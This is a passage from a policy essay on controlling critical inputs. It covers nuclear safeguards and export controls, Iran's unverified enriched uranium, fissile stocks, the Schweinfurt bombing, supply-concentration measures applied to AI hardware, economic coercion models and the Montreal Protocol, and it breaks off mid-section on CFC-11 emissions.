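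The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* argues that the significant quantities set for plutonium and HEU have no sound technical basis and should be much lower. If so, inspectors could meet their goal and still miss enough material for a weapon. Lower values would require more frequent and more precise checks, but the measurement error at a large reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, can already exceed one significant quantity in a year. The time goals are useful only if other governments can respond to an alarm before the material is made into a weapon.

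The other half of the system deals with trade. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments and keeps two lists. The first, the "trigger list", covers goods made especially for nuclear use, and exporting them triggers a demand for safeguards in the buyer's country. The group added the second list, which covers dual-use goods, in 1992, after inspectors in Iraq discovered how far a secret weapons programme had advanced using ordinary industrial imports.

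Each member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group issues its own export licences, and the group cannot punish a careless member. It works by consensus, and in 2008 its members agreed to exempt India from the rule that a buyer must have safeguards on all its nuclear facilities. That decision weakened the group's original purpose, because the group was formed in response to India's use of imported equipment.

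### Fewer nuclear states than people feared

In March 1963, when there were four nuclear powers, President Kennedy said he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. Gujarat Samachar's *Global nuclear arsenal modernisation accelerates as arms control weakens* (2026), reporting figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists nine today: the five recognised nuclear-weapon states plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six weapons and later dismantled them.

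Kennedy's figures were a warning about what would happen if diplomacy failed, so the gap between them and the present number can't measure the success of any one policy. They also assumed that countries able to build the bomb would generally want it, and many did not. Sweden had the skills and its own uranium, but dropped its weapons plans in the 1960s as public opposition and the harm to its conventional forces became clearer. West Germany and Japan built large nuclear industries under American protection. Japan owns 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium, more than five thousand significant quantities, and has no nuclear weapons. An alliance, a strong public taboo and a treaty commitment probably explain the absence of weapons better than any shortage of material.

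In other cases, the effects of supply control and political pressure are hard to separate. In the mid-1970s South Korea, which had a secret weapons programme, tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. The purchase fell through after the United States threatened its security and economic ties with South Korea. The threat was effective because South Korea depended on the alliance. But South Korea also could not easily build the plant itself, so it had to attempt a foreign purchase, which the United States could oppose. Without this chokepoint, the Americans might have learned of the project too late to stop it.

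*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) supports this explanation. It found that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons, although such programmes add to their technical ability. Miller argues that an energy programme draws outside attention to any parallel weapons work and gives the country more to lose from sanctions, such as its supply of foreign fuel. If he is right, part of the benefit of control comes from knowing what a country is doing and having something to withdraw. Supply controls don't deserve all the credit for the gap between Kennedy's figures and today's nine nuclear states, but it would have been harder for alliances and norms to limit the spread of weapons if fissile material had been easy to get.

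### Khan's customers and Kemp's objection

The most damaging failure of export control began with Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European enrichment company. Urenco used gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the two main isotopes of uranium. Khan returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and, just as usefully, the names of the firms that made the parts. Pakistan then bought much of what it needed from European companies, often as separate components that the export rules of the time did not cover.

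From the late 1980s Khan and his associates sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. They spread the work across several countries, making parts in a Malaysian factory and shipping goods through Dubai, so no licensing office saw the whole order. In October 2003 American and European authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

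Once Khan had left with the designs, no government could recall them. The Bucy task force had described this danger in 1976, when it ranked know-how above finished products. But Khan's customers didn't benefit equally. Libya spent years and a great deal of money on his goods without producing a useful amount of enriched uranium, while North Korea, which had far more nuclear expertise of its own, built working plants.

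Smuggling networks like Khan's are a form of leakage, which governments can try to reduce with better licensing and policing. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and former State Department adviser, raised a more basic objection in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), arguing that nearly all states could now build a basic 1960s-type centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. If he is right, a determined state doesn't need to smuggle anything, and export controls won't stop it however well officials enforce them.

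Kemp's evidence is the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. Nextgov's *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) reported his finding that fourteen of them had acquired centrifuges with few people and modest technical resources, which many or most developing countries could match today. He thought that access to technology had stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s, because the machines stayed the same while the countries' industries improved. MIT News, introducing an interview with him, wrote that present policies would not have stopped the programmes he studied. Kemp concluded that governments should do more to address why countries want nuclear weapons.

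Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, broadly welcomed the argument in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. He called Kemp's article well researched but doubted that it would settle a question that had divided American specialists since 1945. The political scientist Jacques Hymans had argued earlier, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), that weapons projects since the 1970s have tended to be slower and to fail more often, largely because political leaders interfered with their scientists and managed them badly. A country may have the workshops Kemp describes but lack an organisation that can use them.

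Kemp's history of centrifuge programmes is good evidence that a determined government can succeed without buying controlled goods, but weaker evidence that controls achieve nothing. Pakistan, Iran and Libya all went to great trouble to buy abroad, presumably because they expected to save time, and the history can't include governments that never tried because the task looked too hard. The most plausible reading is that export controls now delay states and make their programmes easier to notice, but can't deny a capable state the material indefinitely. Guarding existing material may still come close to denying it to terrorist groups, because they can't realistically build and hide an enrichment plant.

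### Iran's missing uranium

A stock of partly enriched uranium can undo much of the delay, because most enrichment work comes at the beginning. About seven in every thousand atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. Starting with a thousand atoms, a plant has to remove more than 800 of the others to reach the 4 per cent or so that a typical power reactor uses. About a dozen atoms remain at 60 per cent and about eight at 90 per cent, so the last step removes only about four. This count ignores losses, but inspectors worry far more about a tonne at 60 per cent than about a tonne of reactor fuel because so few atoms are left to remove.

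A 2015 agreement barred Iran from enriching uranium above 3.67 per cent. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60 per cent. By the time Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to that level. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said this was enough for as many as ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* (2026). Grossi added that this did not mean Iran had a weapon, and Iran has always said its programme is peaceful.

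The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of June, after the bombing was over. They have not returned to the damaged sites. Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, according to the IAEA report reproduced in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). War broke out again in late February 2026. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but did not get into any other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

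According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the IAEA reported on 13 November 2026 that it can't verify the state or location of the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched material, or of another 8,599.6 kilograms at lower enrichment. The agency's guidelines call for a monthly check on such highly enriched material, but inspectors haven't made one for about seventeen months. Grossi can't conclude that Iran has kept the material in peaceful use, and he hasn't concluded that Iran diverted it. Some of it may be under rubble, and some may have been moved.

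The agency also doesn't know the exact location of an enrichment plant that Iran has declared at Isfahan, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *معهد أميركي يرصد منشأة إيرانية محصنة تحت الأرض قيد البناء السريع* (2026). On 25 November the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, published satellite images of a new underground site that Iran is digging near Isfahan. The site's purpose is unclear, and The Times of Israel's *US think tank says Iran rapidly building underground facility* (2026) quotes the group as saying only that a nuclear use "cannot be ruled out".

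*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at an IAEA board meeting on 19 November and pressed it to readmit inspectors. But Iran, China and Russia want a full end to hostilities and credible guarantees against further attacks before verification resumes, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The bombing destroyed plants that Iran would need to make more material, but it ended the near-daily inspections from which other governments learned where the existing material was.

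### The material that already exists

Iran's 440.9 kilograms is a tiny part of the world's fissile material. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), an independent group of arms-control experts, estimates the total each year. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026) put it at about 1,240 tonnes of HEU, some 2,800 times Iran's stock, and 570 tonnes of separated plutonium at the start of 2025.

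| Stock at the start of 2025 | In weapons or available for them | Not available for weapons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HEU | about 1,100 tonnes | about 140 tonnes | about 1,240 tonnes |
| Separated plutonium | about 140 tonnes | about 430 tonnes | about 570 tonnes |

"Not available" means the material came from outside a weapons programme or its owner has promised not to use it in weapons. Outsiders can check few of these promises. International safeguards cover less than 8 tonnes of the HEU, or under 1 per cent. Coverage is better for plutonium, with about 165 tonnes under safeguards or some form of monitoring, but that includes 15 tonnes of Russian material that American inspectors are probably no longer visiting.

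Civilian stocks also keep growing in some places. Russia declared 66.1 tonnes of civilian plutonium for 2024, up from 64.9 tonnes the year before, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). Britain held 140.9 tonnes, including 24.1 tonnes owned by other countries. China has filed no report since the one for 2016, which listed 40.9 kilograms.

A few countries are still adding to their military stocks. India and Pakistan produce plutonium for weapons, Pakistan also produces HEU for them, and IPFM believes Israel produces plutonium. North Korea can make both materials, and IPFM's *Fissile material production* (2026) lists a new enrichment facility there. Meanwhile, efforts to reduce older stocks have been reversed. In May 2025 the United States ended a programme to dilute and bury surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry. That October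 Russia formally left an agreement requiring each side to dispose of plutonium from its weapons programme. France has said it will make new weapons as necessary from material it recovered when it shrank its arsenal in the 1990s.

Because every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, outsiders can use a country's stocks to estimate its arsenal. SIPRI bases its warhead estimates partly on how much plutonium and HEU each country has probably produced. Such estimates became more important in February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired and the two countries' official figures stopped.

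Since the 1990s, diplomats have discussed a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons. Pakistan has blocked negotiations since 2009, arguing that a ban on new production alone would lock in India's larger stocks. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states would give up little under such a ban, since they already have more material than they need for their present arsenals.

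## Substitutes, stocks and concentrated suppliers

Nothing can replace fissile material in a nuclear weapon, but most inputs are easier to do without. When a government cuts off the main supplier of something, buyers may live off their stocks, use less, or switch to another product or seller. The supplier's market share isn't a measure of how well buyers can adapt. The American bombing of Germany's ball-bearing plants in 1943 is a well-documented example.

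### The raids on Schweinfurt

Ball bearings are rings of small steel balls that let a shaft turn with little friction. Tanks, trucks, aircraft engines and the machines that make weapons all need them. In 1943 about half of Germany's ball bearings came from plants in and around the Bavarian town of Schweinfurt. One of the groups that favoured attacking these plants was the Enemy Objectives Unit (EOU), a team of American civilian analysts in London who advised the US air forces on what to bomb.

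Rostow, one of the unit's economists, describes its methods in *The Beginnings of Air Targeting*. Its analysts visited British factories that used the same processes as German ones, recorded the markings on a pile of German bearings, and wrote 285 reports on individual plants. The EOU chose targets by starting with a particular military aim and a date. It compared the damage from each possible attack with the resources it would take, allowing for the ways a resourceful economy could shift losses away from its armed forces. It then recommended hitting a small set of targets repeatedly until they were thoroughly crippled. The analysts were dissatisfied with two more common approaches. A British handbook recommended bombing the largest plants in a variety of industries, and air force officers wanted to know which industries the whole German economy depended on.

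The date mattered because a loss of production takes time to reach the front. The EOU treated each type of weapon as a pool that losses drain and new production refills. In April 1943 it used these estimates:

| German equipment | Front-line strength | Monthly production | Monthly losses | Months for losses to equal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 2,000 | 650 | 650 | 3 |
| Tanks | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
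| Submarines | 300 | 22 | 6 | 50 |
| Army trucks | 400,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 50 |

If fighter production stopped, losses would halve the force in about six weeks. But a shortage of bearings would not stop production at once, because factories had stocks of bearings and half-finished equipment. Even on optimistic assumptions, the EOU expected five months to pass between the end of bearing production and the loss of half the fighters. For tanks it expected nine months, including the five that battlefield losses would take to halve the force once tank production stopped. These estimates imply that the stocks and half-finished equipment would delay the effect by roughly three and a half months for fighters and four for tanks. The EOU expected no decisive effect on submarines or trucks soon enough to be useful, and concluded that the raids should begin as long before the invasion of France as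 possible.

The planners assumed that Germany would give aircraft first call on the remaining bearings, so they hoped a shortage would damage the rest of its war production and did not expect it to ground the air force. The alternatives they studied included copper, steel, synthetic rubber and grinding wheels, but bearings looked like the easiest and most practical way to affect everything at once.

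American bombers attacked Schweinfurt on 17 August 1943. In September, output there was 35 per cent of its earlier level, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945), an official inquiry whose staff examined German factories and records. A second raid on 14 October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost about sixty bombers. The air force stopped sending bombers so deep into Germany without fighter escorts and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months.

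Germany used the pause to spread production across more sites and repair its machines, which the bombs had damaged less than the buildings. Designers changed equipment to use other types of bearing, and manufacturers drew on their stocks. By the autumn of 1944, output had returned to its pre-raid level. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

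German industry had a lot of slack. Many factories worked a single shift, so they could replace wrecked machines with ones they had used only part of the time. Traders and households also held large stocks of consumer goods. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, one of the Survey's directors, wrote many years later in Outlook India that the attacks on ball-bearing plants had been "sadly useless".

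Galbraith's verdict is fair about the raids but less so about the choice of target. The EOU had called for persistent attacks, and the four-month pause lasted about as long as the cushion its estimates implied. Rostow also complains that British bombers kept attacking cities instead of joining the campaign. Albert Speer, Germany's armaments minister, said after the war that continued raids on the bearing plants would have done grave damage to arms production. The Schweinfurt raids show that Germany could lose much of its main supplier's output for several months without an evident drop in weapons production, but they don't show what a lasting loss of bearings would have done.

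The air forces had better results with oil, although its production was much more spread out. In February 1944 the EOU counted 23 synthetic-fuel plants and 31 refineries that together produced over 90 per cent of the Axis supply. It estimated that stocks would last only several months of military operations. By then the bombers also had long-range escorts and could return to a target more often. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found that synthetic-fuel output fell from 316,000 tons a month before the attacks to 17,000 tons in September 1944. Rostow considered the attacks on oil the bombers' greatest contribution to the war. He had an interest in saying so, since his unit had recommended them, but the fall in output supports his view.

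### Essential goods and essential uses

The American economist Mancur Olson concluded more broadly from the bombing that there are no essential goods, only essential uses, which people can generally meet in many ways (Harrison, 2019, *Economic warfare*). Letting a shaft turn is an essential use, for example, but a ball bearing is only one way to do it.

Olson was especially critical of planners who relied on input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. A simple model based on such a table assumes that a factory always needs the same amount of each input for each unit it makes, so halving the supply of bearings halves the number of tanks. Harrison points out in a VoxEU column that the model gives this result only because it rules out substitution. In reality, Germany could take bearings from less important products and move workers and machinery into rebuilding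 the lost plants.

Olson later applied the idea to food. He asked how Britain, which depended heavily on trade, had survived blockades in the Napoleonic War and both world wars. It survived partly because farmers ploughed up pasture to grow grain and potatoes, which feed more people per acre than livestock. The country could therefore manage with less meat and fewer imports.

These substitutions left civilians without some goods, so losing a replaceable input can still strain an economy. Olson was writing about nations at war, whose governments could direct labour and draw on large civilian industries. His argument applies less well to a small group trying to make one weapon.

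### What a concentration index measures

Analysts often begin a search for chokepoints with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all suppliers' market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. Four suppliers with a quarter of the market each give 4 × 25², or 2,500, while a single supplier gives the maximum of 100², or 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the measure in 1945 while studying how countries gain power over smaller trading partners. Competition authorities now use it to judge mergers, and those in the United States consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

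In the working paper *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026) uses the index to compare the inputs that AI systems need. These include high-bandwidth memory (a fast type of memory chip), advanced packaging (which joins processors and memory into one unit) and lithography (which prints circuit patterns on silicon).

| Layer | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
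| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | about 9,800 | 1.0 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1.0 |

Concentration rises sharply from the models people use to the materials and machines behind them. Akimitsu argues that public debate has focused on the wrong end of the chain. The lithography score, however, refers to one company, while the gallium score refers to one country, China, which may have several producers. Treating a country as a single supplier makes sense only if its government can control what all its companies export.

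Squaring also makes the largest supplier dominate the score. One firm does close to 90 per cent of advanced packaging, and 90² alone is 8,100. The score would be 8,200 if a single rival did the other 10 per cent, and 8,102 if fifty small firms split it equally. The index therefore barely reflects how the remaining tenth of supply is divided, even though a buyer would turn to those suppliers if the leader refused to sell.

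Ranking targets by concentration can be misleading. In wartime Germany, it would have led a planner to prefer bearings to oil. If each place counts as one supplier, Schweinfurt alone adds 2,500 points to the concentration index for German bearings, whereas fifty-four equally large fuel plants would have a total index of less than 200.

Akimitsu acknowledges economists' warnings that concentration is an unreliable measure of market power and that concentration scores depend heavily on how an analyst defines the market. A producer may have a large share of the market for ball bearings but a smaller share of the market for all bearings. Akimitsu thinks the AI layers avoid this problem because each is a single step that users can't get around. That may be true, but engineers have to establish it, because market shares don't show whether users can get around a step.

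The index also describes a market that is still working, and it omits stocks, unused capacity, smuggling, and the time a new producer would need. Akimitsu argues that a price rise for an input early in the chain usually matters little, because the input is a small part of the final product's cost, so the real danger is losing the input altogether. If that happens, the response of buyers and rival producers matters most. For minerals with reported reserves, the paper finds that deposits are less concentrated than refining, so other countries could eventually build some of the missing capacity.

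### The value of a small alternative supplier

To estimate how much a cut-off would hurt, an analyst needs to combine market share with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers can replace one supplier's product with another's. *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) does this for countries that depend on the United States or China.

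Imagine a country that buys one kind of input from several foreign suppliers, each with a slightly different version. The price index of this basket is the lowest cost of getting a given amount of use out of it. In the standard model with a constant elasticity, the index depends on a sum to which each supplier contributes in proportion to its share of the country's spending on the basket. Suppose a state withholds suppliers whose combined share is ω, so that their contributions disappear and a fraction 1 − ω of the sum remains. The price index varies with that sum raised to the power −1/(σ − 1), where σ is the elasticity and is greater than 1. The index therefore rises by this factor:

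price increase = (1 / (1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

When σ is high, the versions are nearly interchangeable and the power is small, so losing some of them costs little. As σ falls towards 1, the power grows without limit and even a minor supplier becomes hard to lose. Clayton and colleagues use a σ of 6 for goods and most services, and 1.78 for financial services, which are harder to replace. The formula then gives these price increases:

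| Share withheld | σ = 6 | σ = 1.78 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 times | 2.4 times |
| 85% | 1.46 times | about 11 times |
| 95% | 1.82 times | about 47 times |
| 99% | 2.51 times | about 370 times |

Raising control from 85 to 95 per cent cuts the supply left to buyers by two-thirds, from 15 to 5 per cent. This raises the factor from 1.46 to 1.82 for goods, and from about 11 to about 47 for finance. The finance values are best read only as signs of severe loss, because economists have little evidence about how buyers behave when they lose nearly all their suppliers, and the assumption that σ stays constant may not hold.

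A country can also turn to its own producers, and the input may be a small part of its spending. Clayton and colleagues include both in their full measure of power, which is the loss a country would suffer if cut off and therefore the most it would concede to avoid that. With their settings, a hypothetical country that imports a fifth of its financial services would see the cost of all its financial services multiply by about 2.5 if it lost 95 per cent of those imports, and by about 1.7 if it lost 85 per cent. One modest alternative that made this difference would reduce the total loss by about 40 per cent, which is substantial but proportionally smaller than the fall from 47 to 11. For goods with the same import share, the factors are only 1.08 and 1.06.

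The model describes the medium run, when buyers have had time to rearrange all their purchases. It assumes the country is too small to affect world prices, and it leaves out indirect dependence, such as Chinese parts inside goods from Vietnam. It also does not include stocks or construction times, both of which the EOU considered in 1943. It may therefore underestimate the damage in the first months of a shortage for a country without reserves, and overestimate the later damage if new producers enter the market.

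Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, apply the result to Russia. After the seizure of Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the much larger financial sanctions of 2022 had somewhat muted effects. The timing fits, but Russia also kept earning money from oil and gas exports, so the payment systems don't fully explain the outcome. They conclude that an alternative with a market share of even 10 per cent lets a medium-sized economy resist much of the pressure. Growth in the alternative's share from 1 to 10 per cent reduces the dominant supplier's power more than further growth does.

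Their argument is about whole economies, but a buyer who needs very little of an input can be even harder to cut off. Suppose the world makes 10,000 of a certain machine a year, and governments controlling 99 per cent of production agree to refuse sales. Other producers still make 100. A secret weapons project that needs five could buy them all from these producers if they were willing to sell, although the governments' large market share might make the purchase easier to notice.

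### Judging a dependency by what happens when supply stops

Governments have started looking for more systematic ways to rank their dependencies. In *Critical Conditions* (Hoover Institution, 2026), Bromley, Freymann and Suzuki propose a rubric with four layers. The first is a map of where a product comes from and who uses it. The second is direct dependence on a hostile state that could exploit its position. The third is indirect dependence on countries that such a state could coerce or sabotage. The fourth is adaptive capacity, or how quickly the affected countries could find other supplies or reduce their needs.

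Bromley and colleagues argue that a map of bottlenecks doesn't tell officials which ones matter more or how likely a rival is to exploit them. They presume that most dependencies are of low or medium importance, and require justification for rating a product "high". If a rival has already tried to exploit a dependency, they treat the outcome as stronger evidence than any projection.

China makes 95 to 98 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in radar and fast electronics. It began requiring export licences in August 2023 and banned sales to the United States in December 2024. Prices outside China rose by 150 per cent or more, but Bromley and colleagues found no public evidence that American defence production had stopped. Private stocks, Japanese production and shipments through other countries helped to make up the shortfall. Bromley and colleagues therefore rated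 gallium only "medium", despite its near-maximum concentration score.

The evidence is limited, since companies and armed forces may not publicise shortages. Some of the adaptation relied on leakage, which China is working to prevent. New Western plants are years from large-scale production, their costs are 30 to 50 per cent higher, and many would still need a Chinese resin to extract the metal. Bromley and colleagues recognise these problems and describe the rating as "trending higher".

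By contrast, they give a "high" rating to LOGINK, a Chinese state platform for tracking cargo, although it reaches only about half of the world's shipping capacity. The platform is free, and no Western competitor operates on a similar scale. It could also show Chinese officials where controlled goods are going, which would help them enforce other export restrictions. The rubric has no formula for combining its layers, so two groups of experts could reach different ratings from the same facts. But the rubric does require experts to consider adaptation, which a concentration index leaves out.

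Other researchers screen large datasets to find dependencies that experts might overlook. The University of Virginia's *Microelectronics Supply Chain Analysis* (2025) used trade records and machine learning to look for countries that dominate materials for electronics and have unusual export patterns. The method identified the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Turkey, the United States and Japan. According to the study, its initial results gave too little weight to China, and trade records reflect past investments, which makes it hard to tell whether buyers need a supplier or merely happen to use it.

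Trade records usually show countries and products but not which companies depend on each other. Inomata, Hisamitsu and colleagues (2026), in *Where is the chokepoint?*, addressed this with a commercial database of more than 600,000 firms and 2.3 million business relationships. The database shows who supplies whom but says little about how much, so they estimated the strength of each link from input-output tables. To measure a carmaker's exposure to a distant chip supplier, they multiply the strengths of the links along each supply route and add up the routes. In their invented example, two routes give:

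(0.5 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.4) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.034

If the chip supplier also owns the next firm in the chain, the 0.5 drops out of both terms, and the exposure doubles to 0.068. Ownership became important in 2025, when the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner and a large factory in China. Exports from its Chinese operations stopped, which disrupted car production until the restrictions eased by November. Inomata and colleagues calculated that Volkswagen was the most exposed of the carmakers they compared.

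Olson's objection to wartime input-output models applies here, because the calculation doesn't account for how easily a firm could replace a supplier. It can also make a cheap component look unimportant, since the strength of each link depends on the value of purchases. If the chips in the invented example cost a tenth as much, the carmaker's exposure score would fall to a tenth, even though the company still couldn't finish a car without them.

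## Controlling the few who make or handle an input

An input that buyers can hardly replace is no use as a chokepoint unless somebody can control it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, named four properties that make control feasible. They were writing about AI, and rated compute high on all four, but the properties also work as general tests:

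- Can an outsider detect that someone is making, holding or using the input?
- Can whoever has it exclude other people from using it?
- Can anyone count how much of it each user has?
- Do only a few actors supply it?

Some inputs clearly fail these tests. A published algorithm is hard to withhold because anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and in the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method. Skill is hard to count. Citation counts, a common measure of a scientist's output, favour older researchers and vary between fields. Sastry and colleagues also point out that the tests are connected, because an input with few suppliers is easier to detect, withhold and count.

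The tests cover only feasibility, so an analyst still has to estimate the input's share of the risk. Whether an input passes is also a matter of judgement, since the ratings are high, medium or low and no rule combines them. Two controls that governments and companies have tried, on ozone-depleting chemicals and on payments to spammers, give a better idea of how much each property contributes.

### Chlorofluorocarbons and the Montreal Protocol

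Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and to clean circuit boards. They are stable near the ground, but high in the atmosphere sunlight breaks them up, and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops.

Hundreds of millions of people owned something containing CFCs, but few companies made the chemicals. In the mid-1980s the United States had five producers, and the largest, DuPont, had about a quarter of the world market. Production required a chemical plant, and CFCs were a physical product sold by the tonne. They therefore did well on all four tests, at least as long as production stayed with the established companies.

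In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to limit both production and consumption. Richer members had to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by 1998. Later amendments required them to stop almost entirely by 1996 and gave developing countries until 2010. The treaty defines a country's consumption as:

consumption = production + imports − exports

If the Montreal Protocol's consumption limits did not count imports, a country could close its own plants and buy the same gases abroad. The treaty also multiplies each gas's tonnage by its ozone-depleting potential, the damage a tonne does to the ozone layer compared with a tonne of CFC-11. A country that switches to a gas half as harmful can therefore use twice as much under the same limit.

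Production could still have moved to countries that stayed out. To prevent this, the treaty required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later to stop selling to them. Members also agreed to restrict imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, an outsider had fewer places to buy the chemicals or sell goods that used them.

Poorer countries reasonably objected that they had caused little of the damage and would have to pay for new equipment. They received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a Multilateral Fund to cover the added cost of switching. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million available if China and India joined. Both did, and the fund has since provided more than $4 billion. The money was probably well spent, because two large countries outside the treaty could have built enough plants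 to undo much of the reduction elsewhere.

Every country has now ratified the treaty. The last full scientific assessment, UNEP's *scientific assessment ozone layer depletion 2022* (2022), confirmed that countries had phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the release date for the next full report. (UNEP is the UN's environment programme, and NOAA is the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency.)

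The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly than production fell, because the gases last for decades and still leak from old equipment and foam. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica have declined by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to their level before the ozone hole appeared. Under the 2022 assessment's projections, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if policies stayed the same.

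The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, according to The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The difference was largely due to the weather, as an unusually strong ring of polar winds prolonged ozone loss in 2026. The hole covered 10.5 million square miles at its largest. Paul Newman, a senior ozone researcher, estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting gases had still been at their 2000 peak.

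### Safe substitutes and workarounds

Governments could accept the treaty because companies found ways to replace CFCs in most uses. Few governments would have agreed if it had meant giving up refrigeration. Spray cans could use hydrocarbons, and electronics firms learned to clean circuit boards with water or to make boards that needed no cleaning. Refrigerator makers turned to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none.

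Many of these replacements were not ready in 1987. DuPont had looked for alternatives in the 1970s but stopped when customers seemed unlikely to pay for them. Limits on CFCs created the missing market, and the companies that made CFCs were well placed to supply it. This gave the few companies being regulated a reason to cooperate, whereas companies that earn their income from a restricted input normally resist the restriction.

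A safe substitute gives lawful users less reason to oppose a control and leaves smugglers with fewer customers. It therefore tends to raise coverage in the formula for harm removed, whereas a workaround raises displacement and so defeats the control.

Safe substitutes were especially effective against CFCs because the harm was a side effect. Refrigerator buyers wanted cooling, and another gas could provide it equally well. When the harm is deliberate, a safe substitute still makes it easier to restrict lawful sales, but it won't satisfy the people the control is aimed at, since someone building a bomb needs a material that can explode.

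"Safe" also means safe in a particular respect. HFCs don't deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol to phase them down. The 2022 assessment estimated that this would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026).

The treaty's largest remaining gap is an exemption for feedstocks, which are chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. The exemption made the treaty easier for the chemical industry to accept. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) explains that negotiators assumed only 0.5 per cent of the amount produced would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the study's findings that feedstock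 use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent now escapes. These figures imply that emissions are about nineteen times what they would be if use had stayed at its 2000 level and the original assumption had been right. The study estimates that emissions at current rates would delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

### The unexpected CFC-11

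By 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly to make foam. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues published measurements in *Nature* that didn't fit those reports. Their method depends on a simple balance. Sunlight destroys a roughly constant fraction of the CFC-11 in the atmosphere each year, so:

emissions = yearly change in the amount present + amount present ÷ average lifetime

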